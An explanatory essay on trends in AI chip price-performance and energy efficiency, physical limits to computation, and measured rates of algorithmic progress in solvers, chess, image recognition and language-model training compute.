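People often say that the price-performance of AI chips improves by about 1.3 times a year. This matches older statements by Epoch AI that leading chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. It also fits the longer trend in Epoch AI's November 2026 overview, where price-performance has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. Similarly, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by 2.5 times a year up to March 2025 while their hardware cost grew by 1.9 times, so performance per dollar grew by 1.3 times a year.

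For the last few years, though, 1.3 looks too low, since it lies below the 90% interval around Epoch AI's newest estimate of 1.49. But most of the acceleration came from the arrival of Blackwell, and one product cycle is too little evidence that the long-run rate has changed. Chips bought in 2024 averaged 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% more than those bought in 2024.

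Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) reports a 30% annual fall in cost, which is a gain of 1.43 times a year, though it is easy to mistake for the same 1.3.

Estimates of energy efficiency have a similar inconsistency. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years, which corresponds to about 40% a year. The November 2026 overview also gives 40%, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29%. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), an improvement of 32% a year. Whole AI supercomputers improved by 34% a year. A range of 29% to 40%, or a log growth rate of 0.26 to 0.34, covers all of these estimates. This is about the same as the rate for computers in general since 2000, so specialised AI chips have not brought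 back the pace of the Dennard era.

Improvements in chip efficiency can also overstate the savings for a data centre's owner. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of the power used in AI data centres to graphics processors. If these became twice as efficient and nothing else changed, total energy for the same work would fall by only about 20%.

Peak operations per second may also be the wrong output to count, because a chip often waits for data from memory while an AI model is answering questions. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports on a newer index that includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of computing power thus became about 1.8 times as useful for this kind of work.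 A price series based on peak speed would not capture that gain.

### When prices rise and technology still improves

The memory shortage that raised computer prices in 2026 began in 2025. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most high-bandwidth memory, and they also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles. Epoch AI describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. That December, a Micron executive called the shortage the worst mismatch between demand and supply in 25 years.

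A shortage can outweigh technical progress. Suppose memory makes up a fifth of a computer's cost and the price of memory triples. The computer now costs 40% more. If its processor is also 30% faster than last year's, performance per dollar falls by 7% (1.3/1.4 ≈ 0.93), even though operations per joule have risen.

Something similar happened to consumer hardware in 2026, when the real price of computers in the United States rose by about 6% in a year. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips had already raised the prices of phones, cars and games consoles in 2025.

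The effect on AI chips is harder to see because Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025 and uses a single price for most chips' whole time on sale, so it would miss a later increase. The shortage probably has less effect on the long-run growth of efficiency than on its level over a few years. High prices give manufacturers a strong reason to build more memory factories, and if prices then return to normal, measured price-performance will jump by as much as it had dropped.

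### Physical limits

Physics sets a firmer limit on operations per joule. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary logic erases information constantly. For example, when a gate takes two bits and outputs one, the inputs usually can't be recovered from the output.

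Current machines are far from this bound. The supercomputer ROMEO-2025, at 71 billion operations per joule, uses about 1.4 × 10^-11 joules for each 64-bit operation, enough in principle to erase five billion bits. The possible improvement depends on how many bits each operation must erase. If it is 64, efficiency could improve nearly 80 million-fold. But a conventional multiplier passes the numbers through roughly ten thousand gates, and if each gate erases a bit, the possible improvement is about 500,000-fold. If supercomputers kept up their recent log growth rate of 0.30 a year, they would reach the bound in roughly 60 years in the first case and 45 in the second.

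An older estimate gives a somewhat shorter time. In 1985, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that the energy used per computation could in theory fall by a factor of 10^11. According to Koomey, the industry had achieved less than five of those eleven orders of magnitude by 2011. Growth since then at 0.27 to 0.30 a year would have added about two more. That leaves at least four, or roughly three more decades at the same pace.

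Today's type of transistor will probably stop improving well before that, because it needs far more energy than Landauer's minimum to switch reliably and to charge the wires between transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the least energy that switching, wiring and leakage could plausibly require. Its central estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the processors of 2023. At 29% to 40% a year, that gain would take 16 to 21 years, so progress by this route would end around 2040.

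Some published limits on how far transistors can shrink are much too generous to be useful. One argument, which builds on Feynman's, implies that transistors could keep shrinking until about 2036, when they would approach the Compton wavelength of the electron. That length is about a hundredth of the width of a silicon atom, so silicon transistors must stop shrinking long before they reach it.

Landauer's bound may also be avoidable through reversible computing, which uses logic that keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Such logic need not erase anything, so it has no minimum energy of this kind. It would need different circuits from those manufacturers now make, and it saves the most energy when it runs slowly, so a reversible computer would need more hardware to do the same work in the same time.

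## Better algorithms for the same problem, from linear programming to image recognition

Better algorithms solve a problem in fewer operations, so they speed up old machines as well as new ones. Transistor physics does not limit this kind of progress, but every problem still takes some minimum number of operations.

### Growth with problem size, and the constant factor

An algorithm often needs roughly c × f(n) operations, where n is the size of the problem, f describes how the work grows with n, and c is a constant. A new algorithm can save work through a smaller c or an f that grows more slowly.

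Sorting a list of n names is the standard example. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, takes about n² steps. Merge sort, which sorts short pieces and then combines them, takes about n × log₂ n steps. The last column of the table shows the result if each merge sort step takes 20 times as long as a bubble sort step.

| n | n² | n log₂ n | Gain | Gain if c is 20 times as large |
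|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 660 | 15 times | 0.75 times |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times | 5 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times | 2,500 times |

With the larger constant, the better method is slower than the other on a list of a hundred names but 2,500 times as fast on a list of a million. The growth rate of an algorithm's efficiency therefore depends on the size of the problem. If the two methods were 40 years apart and had equal constants, the log growth rate would be 0.12 per year for lists of a thousand names and 0.27 for lists of a million.

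### A survey of 113 problems

In 2010, a council of scientific advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Their evidence came from a single kind of program, the linear solver. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers a much wider range of algorithms.

Sherry and Thompson identified 11 subfields of computer science from the courses of 20 leading universities. For each subfield, they chose one prominent textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57 books. They counted each problem that a textbook discussed and at least one research paper had addressed as an "algorithm family", which gave 113 families. They then searched more than 1,100 papers for improvements, counting only those that made f grow more slowly in the worst case and still guaranteed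 an exact answer. For hardware, they used scores on SPEC's integer benchmarks from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 0.14 |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 0.25 |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Some already had the best possible algorithm, and others remained impractically slow. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of these began with an algorithm that took exponential time, meaning that each extra item in the input multiplied the work, and later gained one that avoided this.

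The medians are sensitive to the choice of textbooks. Nearly half of the families are close to zero and the median family is just above them, so a slightly different choice might have put it in that group.

Ignoring the constant c could have exaggerated the gains if newer algorithms tend to have larger constants. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the number of steps, and found that including the constant made almost no difference. One exception is the Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, published in 1990, whose constant is so large that apparently nobody has ever implemented it. The survey leaves out approximate methods, better use of parallel hardware and improvements that only reduce c, all of which matter a great deal in practice.

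### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best values for many quantities when the goal and constraints are linear. For example, it can find the cheapest way to supply a thousand shops from ten warehouses. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Companies have paid for fast solvers since the 1980s, so there is a long record of their speed.

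In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared the leading solvers from the start and end of that period, using whichever was fastest on each problem. To isolate the effect of hardware, they ran an unchanged solver from 2000 on a Pentium III and on a modern Intel processor, where it was about 20 times as fast. Better algorithms contributed another factor of about nine for linear programs and 50 for mixed-integer ones. Over 19 years, those factors give annual log growth rates of 0.16 for hardware, 0.12 for linear programming and 0.21 for mixed-integer programming.

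The factor of 50 leaves out the most impressive cases. One standard collection contains 149 problems that no old solver could solve within 24 hours, so no speed ratio exists for them. Koch and colleagues note that modern solvers finish many such problems in seconds. They also write that a better algorithm usually makes a problem solvable for the first time, then algorithms and hardware both speed it up for some years, and once it is easy only hardware helps.

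*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude for mixed-integer solvers. It also reports that linear programming increasingly uses graphics processors. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them.

Progress before 2012 looks much faster. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) plots 21 years of results for 1,892 mixed-integer problems, with hardware held fixed. Speed doubled every 13 months, a log growth rate of 0.64 a year. Over the 21 years, that is a gain of roughly 680,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. The results came from Robert Bixby, who headed the solver company Gurobi and, as Hernandez and Brown point out, had an incentive to show large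 gains.

The method of averaging matters at least as much as the incentive. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) uses earlier tests by Bixby to report that mixed-integer solvers roughly doubled in speed each year. The main series covers versions of the CPLEX solver from 1991 to 2007, and doubling every year for those 16 years would give a speed-up of about 65,000-fold. But when Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly, the average speed-up was only 68-fold, or 0.26 a year. Both comparisons seem to use the same collection of problems.

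The time limit probably explains much of the gap. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, and each failed attempt presumably counted as 30,000 seconds, however long a full solution would have taken. Comparing each version with the next avoids most of this distortion, because neighbouring versions solve mostly the same problems.

### Old software on new machines, and the reverse

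Another way to separate the two kinds of progress is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of determining whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They gave each program 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas.

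| Formulas solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. Twenty years of hardware progress only raised the number of formulas the 1996 solver could solve from 73 to 76. These counts can't be converted into a growth rate, and Fichte and colleagues warn that other formulas or solvers might give a different result.

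Chess has a longer history, and Elo ratings, calculated from game results, measure playing strength consistently. Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades and that roughly half of the gain came from hardware, though the estimates are very noisy. A 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski found hardware about twice as important as software.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes a larger share of the progress to software. It pitted the 2013 version of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, against the 2021 version. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Over the same period, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. The log growth rate was therefore 0.43 a year for software and 0.26 for hardware, although the test covered only very fast games.

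The disagreement comes partly from the level of play at which engines are compared. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, points out that programmers design new engines for the computers of their day. A comparison at a modern level of play therefore measures both general improvements in software and its adaptation to larger computers. At an older level, the benefit of that adaptation mostly disappears. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while hardware has improved more than 1,000-fold since then.

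Progress in software may also depend on progress in hardware. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that researchers have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but too little computing power to test them all. If so, faster machines let them test more ideas, and some of the gain credited to software is an indirect effect of better hardware.

### Smooth progress or rare jumps

Sherry and Thompson describe large but infrequent improvements, while Grace found that most progress was incremental and fairly smooth over several years. Their findings differ mainly because they aggregate improvements differently.

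Progress on a single problem comes in steps. One example is finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. The first published algorithm, in 1977, took about n³ steps, and by 1982 a series of improvements had reduced this to n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold gain in five years. There has been no further gain, because any algorithm has to read all n numbers. The log growth rate from 1977 to 2019 averages 0.66 a year, but all of the growth came in the first five years.

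A solver combines many techniques, and a benchmark averages over hundreds of problems, so most individual improvements can't be seen in the overall trend, but a few can. One release of CPLEX was almost ten times as fast as the one before, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), mainly because its developers had added cutting planes. These are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones, and mathematicians had worked out much of the theory long before. In chess, Grace found steady progress for decades, then a large jump in 2008 with the program Rybka 3, and then almost no progress up to 2013.

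Progress on exact algorithms has also slowed. By Sherry and Thompson's count, researchers improved 34% of known algorithm families in the 1970s, and the share fell in later decades. This may be because many problems had reached their theoretical limit, the remaining ideas were harder to find, or researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

### Image recognition

Nobody can write down an f(n) for neural networks, so researchers measure how much computation it takes to train a network to a given accuracy. They have usually tested networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured progress from AlexNet, a network that beat its competitors by a wide margin in 2012.

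Hernandez and Brown retrained newer network designs and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. To match it, a network had to include the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. By 2019, the best design needed 1/44 as many operations as AlexNet. It needed 1/22 as many passes through the training pictures and half as many operations on each pass. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, a log growth rate of 0.52 a year, compared with 0.34 for Moore's law.

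The 44-fold gain depends partly on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for adjusting the newer networks during training often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, retrained nothing. They fitted a formula to published results for 124 ImageNet models, in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training pictures and the year. With the number of pictures held fixed, the time for the required compute to halve is

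0.693 × (effect of compute) / (effect of one year)

where the effect of compute is per unit of its natural logarithm. The fitted effects, 0.154 and 0.159, give eight months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gives an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is the 2.5-fold yearly fall already mentioned, or a log growth rate of about 0.93. Even the slow end of the interval is 0.33, about eleven times the growth rate of world GDP.

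Erdil and Besiroglu think their rate is higher than Hernandez and Brown's partly because AlexNet's accuracy is so easy to reach. Their model implies a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy on the first guess, 5.4 months at 84% and about 20 days at 88%. Early designs could hardly reach 88% however much computation they used, so almost any later design appears to save an enormous amount of computation. Much the same problem arises in sorting and chess, where the measured gain also grows with the difficulty of the task.

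Their formula also assumes a constant rate of progress. They say the data are too sparse to show whether the rate was constant, so the nine-month figure is an average and not evidence that the growth was exponential.

For language models, a study quoted in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found a similar halving time of about eight months for 2012–2023. But estimates of recent AI efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

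### Which problems get measured

The fastest rates come from problems that attracted a lot of money and effort.

| Problem | Period | Log growth rate, algorithms | Log growth rate, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median textbook problem, n = 1,000 | since 1940 at the earliest | 0.06 | |
| SAT competitions | 2007–2011 | 0.05 to 0.14 | |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
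| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2021 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Image recognition, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Mixed-integer programming, Bixby's tests | 21 years to about 2012 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu | from 2012 | 0.93 | |

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware in the areas she studied, which also included Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulation. But she warned that many of her figures were optimistic, because people write about problems that have seen fast progress, and some of her physics examples came from a report that argued for more funding. She trusted competitions more, because the organisers commit to a test before anyone knows the results. Her SAT competition figures, at 5% to 15% a year, are among the lowest in the table. Progress was much faster on SAT formulas that researchers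 picked out afterwards, one of which took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996.

These rates overstate progress for algorithms in general, although the rate for a particular problem can be too low, as with the solvers' 149 unsolved cases. Every rate in the table is above world GDP growth of 0.03. But for nearly half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families, better exact algorithms contributed almost nothing, and users have had to rely mainly on hardware or approximate methods.

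### Wirth's law

Everyday software gives a different impression. In 1995, the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth wrote that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. He credited the idea to Martin Reiser, but it became known as Wirth's law. Wirth blamed unnecessary features and hardware fast enough to make the waste tolerable. Gates's law, a later joke not based on measurements, is that the speed of software halves every 18 months, just enough to cancel the popular version of Moore's law.

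Wirth's law can be true even while algorithms improve, because the software's task also changes. A new word processor does more than an old one, whether or not the extra work is useful. An unchanged program generally runs faster on a new machine, as the solver from 2000 did.

A contest called DAWNBench gives some evidence of how much waste ordinary programming can leave. Entrants tried to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as cheaply as possible. According to Hernandez and Brown, the entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184-fold, in less than a year. Better algorithms had reduced the operations needed for that accuracy only tenfold in about four years. Cheaper cloud computing helped lower the cost, but so did keeping the chips busy, which earlier programs had done badly. Most software never gets that kind of attention, so its users probably see less improvement than the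 figures for chips and algorithms suggest.

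## How fast the training compute needed by language models falls

Training a language model of fixed ability takes less computation every year, but estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of about 1.6 to 20 (log growth rates of 0.45 and 3.0). Part of the spread is noise from small datasets. The rest comes from disagreement over whether better training data counts as an improvement, and from measuring the reduction on models of very different sizes.

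### The leftward shift

Models built by the same recipe lie on a rising curve when their ability is plotted against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. A better recipe moves the curve to the left, because the same ability takes fewer operations. The efficiency gain is the factor by which the required compute falls. This is the same idea as algorithmic efficiency in image recognition, except that the recipe includes the training data as well as the algorithm. Epoch AI therefore prefers the term "software progress" in a 2026 review by its researcher Anson Ho.

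Suppose a laboratory needs 10^24 operations to reach some test score with this year's training recipe and 2 × 10^23 with next year's. The gain is 5, and g is 1.61 per year. The laboratory can use fewer operations to reach the same score, or it can use all 10^24 and get a model that would have taken 5 × 10^24 with the old recipe. Researchers call that larger number "effective compute".

Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI uses other GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match that score, which implies that training efficiency grew 2 to 5 times a year.

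In the made-up example, the old and new curves are parallel, so the gain is 5 at every level of ability. If the new curve is also steeper, the improvement is called scale-dependent. The gain might then be 2 for a small model and 50 for a large one, so no single number describes it.

### Estimates from existing models

Researchers have two ways to estimate how fast the required training compute falls, using models that other people have already trained. In one, they choose a narrow band of ability, find the first model to reach it, and then pick out each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. They plot the logarithm of each of these models' training compute against its release date and fit a line, whose slope gives the rate.

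The alternative is to write down a formula that relates ability, compute and date, and fit it to all the models at once, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image recognition. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

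L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Progress is represented by letting N and D each grow by a constant proportion every year, as if newer models were larger, and trained on more text, than they really were. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two log growth rates add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency.

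The fit showed the compute needed halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. According to Epoch AI, updated data widened the interval for the yearly gain to between 1.5 and 64 times. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they point out that they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

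Loss on old text collections is a poor guide to what recent models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To find k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is 0.297/0.168 = 1.77, or a gain of about 6 times a year.

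The estimated gain depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family's k of 0.20 gives a gain of 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20 times. A lower k gives a larger gain because if compute adds less ability, better recipes must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different.

They also estimated k from all the models at once, which gave 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, depending on which models defined the frontier. But newer models have both more compute and better recipes, so this method attributes too much of the improvement to compute. A plain regression of ability on compute and date gave 20 times a year. Drawing lines through ten overlapping bands of ability gave estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of 10.

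In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a study of how slower compute growth would affect the length of the tasks AI can complete, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that the training compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 a year. Also in 2025, Aaron Scher, whose figures appear in the Epoch AI review, drew lines through recent models and got a median factor of 16 a year. His overall guess was 20.

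| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Formula, loss on text | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 1.10 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Formula | 3 times | 2 to 40 | 1.10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Formula, 38 tests | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 1.79 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines | 10 times | 2 to 400 | 2.30 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Plain regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 | 3.00 |
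| Scher, 2025 | Lines | 16 times | 2 to 200 | 2.77 |

(The ranges are not all of one kind. Most are 95% intervals, but Scher's is an 80% interval around the guess of 20, and the range of 2 to 400 is simply the spread across bands.)

In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho, the first author of two of these studies, gives a best guess that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is a judgement, and Ho admits it might change from day to day. It is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Laboratories publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to measure a trend. One estimate in the review is that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests, but that was a single step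 and is weak evidence of a yearly rate.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing tests whose results the big laboratories publicise with tests they ignore. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised tests. This difference equals about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier and was not statistically significant, so such tuning probably explains little of the measured growth.

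### Absurd rates and uneven laboratories

In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models had similar ability, but GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute. This difference had almost nothing to do with the month between the releases, because xAI had used far more compute than OpenAI needed. Treating it as a fivefold gain in one month would wrongly imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

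Any trend line through a few models has this problem to a lesser degree. The fall looks too steep if the first model used compute wastefully or if the last model's compute is underestimated, and a short gap between releases magnifies either error. In one of Scher's ability bands, the estimated fall was a factor of 30,000 a year. Taking the median across bands removes such extreme cases, but the result is still noisy because it rests on only ten noisy estimates.

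Fitting a formula to hundreds of models avoids the worst of this, but the 2024 formula treats every laboratory's recipe as equally good at any given date, which is false. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains how this can bias the estimated rate of progress. As with image recognition, that rate is the effect of one year divided by the effect of more data or parameters. If laboratories with better recipes also use more data, the fitted effect of data includes some of the effect of their recipes, which makes the divisor too large and the rate too low. If they use less data, because they can stay ahead without it, the rate comes out too high.

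The correlation between recipe quality and dataset size could be positive or negative. Companies with large datasets tend to have skilled engineers, but a company that is already ahead has less reason to pay for scale. Whitfill ran a simulation with the real models' dates and dataset sizes, and set the true growth rate at 0.45 a year. The estimated rate was 0.165 a year when the correlation was 0.5, and 0.93 when it was −0.5.

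Some evidence suggests an overestimate. In experiments that hold the recipe fixed, the exponent β, which governs the effect of more data, is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Because the growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, a value nine times too small would make the growth rate nine times too large. If this applied to the whole estimate, g would fall from about 1.0 to 0.11, or 12% a year. That is slower than hardware has improved, but still nearly four times the growth rate of world GDP. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the difference to the scale of its models.

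The benchmark study avoids part of the problem by estimating k within model families that share a training recipe, but this leaves only twelve models for the estimate.

### Retraining the old designs

In an experiment, the same people train every model, so differences between laboratories don't distort the comparison. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt old and new training recipes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to see whether they could reproduce the 22,000-fold gain.

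Gundlach and colleagues started with the LSTM, the leading design for language models until about 2017, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Its successor, the transformer, processes all the words in a passage in parallel, and nearly all current language models use it. Developers have since made many small changes to the transformer's components. In a procedure called ablation, the researchers changed these components one at a time in a small transformer and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

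Most changes were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from the LSTM, gave 21.7. But a model with all the changes at once was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, because the changes partly do the same job. For improvements they could not test, the researchers used published estimates:

- about 2 for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text
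- up to 3 for better data
- about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into pieces

This brings the total to about 76, which leaves a gap of 290-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, reaching about 77 times when they extended the two curves to the compute budgets of 2017.

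The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most extra compute into model size. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a finding known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they used to demonstrate it. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute in small training runs and more in large ones.

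For the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the extrapolated gains since the LSTM are as follows.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The total corresponds to a 2.1-fold gain per year from 2012 to 2023, or a log growth rate of 0.74. These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The first version, from November 2025, extrapolated to 10^23 operations and gave a total of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold per year according to Epoch AI. That seemed to explain the whole 22,000-fold gain. The revised total is smaller than that gain by a factor of 6.5, but still accounts for about four fifths of it on a logarithmic scale.

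The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The experiments went up to about 10^18 operations, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the first version extended its curves by five orders of magnitude or more. The revised version stops sooner but still goes far beyond anything the researchers trained. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the total a lot. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, which transformers have had for years. The figure of 3.7 for rebalancing also assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, but nobody knows what many of them did.

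### How a single invention can look like steady progress

If the gain from transformers grows with scale, measured efficiency can keep rising even when nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of models that share one modern design but use ever more training compute. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

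Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this misleads an observer who measures progress against the older algorithm. The observer sees the gap widen each year and assumes that new algorithms are the cause, when a single past invention gives a larger advantage as compute budgets grow.

In the example, compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year (g = 1.41), and efficiency relative to the LSTM has grown 63% a year (g = 0.49). Efficiency therefore rises roughly as the 0.35th power of compute, or about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase. If training compute grew by only 3% a year, this part of efficiency growth would drop to about 0.01 a year. It depends much more on spending than a better sorting method would, which matters for whether the economy can limit progress.

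It also means that small developers have gained far less from better algorithms than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from a decade of Moore's law.

Some dispute that the earlier estimates made this error. The 2024 dataset includes many models from after 2018, trained at different dates with similar amounts of compute. If the later ones were no better than earlier ones trained with similar compute, the fit should have shown no progress. But date and compute rise together so closely that the fit can hardly separate their effects. Anson Ho, whose own estimate is among those in question, writes in the Epoch AI review that scale dependence and better data together make almost all the existing estimates misleading, but he warns against relying too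 much on one paper.

### Progress at a fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, gives a cleaner measurement for small models. Entrants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a set loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The data and model size stay the same, and the organisers publish every record.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimated the operations behind each record and found that they had fallen roughly 30-fold from a 2019 design. Over the seven years to 2026, that is a factor of about 1.6 a year, or a g of 0.48. Almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations rather than running the chips more efficiently. The earlier experiments imply nearly the same rate, a factor of 1.58 a year, for models trained with about 10^18 operations.

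The two sources agree less closely over the years that both cover. From 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun a 6.77-fold gain. The speedrun may overstate progress, because entrants can use tricks that work only for its particular target, and the gains were slightly larger for small models than for bigger ones. But it also leaves out gains from better data, which Gundlach estimates very roughly at another tenfold. Including them would raise the rate to about 2.2 times a year.

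Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar conclusion by listing the known improvements. Apart from the transformer itself and the correction to model size, Byrnes credits better learning algorithms with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Mixture of experts accounts for a factor of two or three of that gain. Techniques for handling long passages were probably important too, but Byrnes could not quantify their effect.

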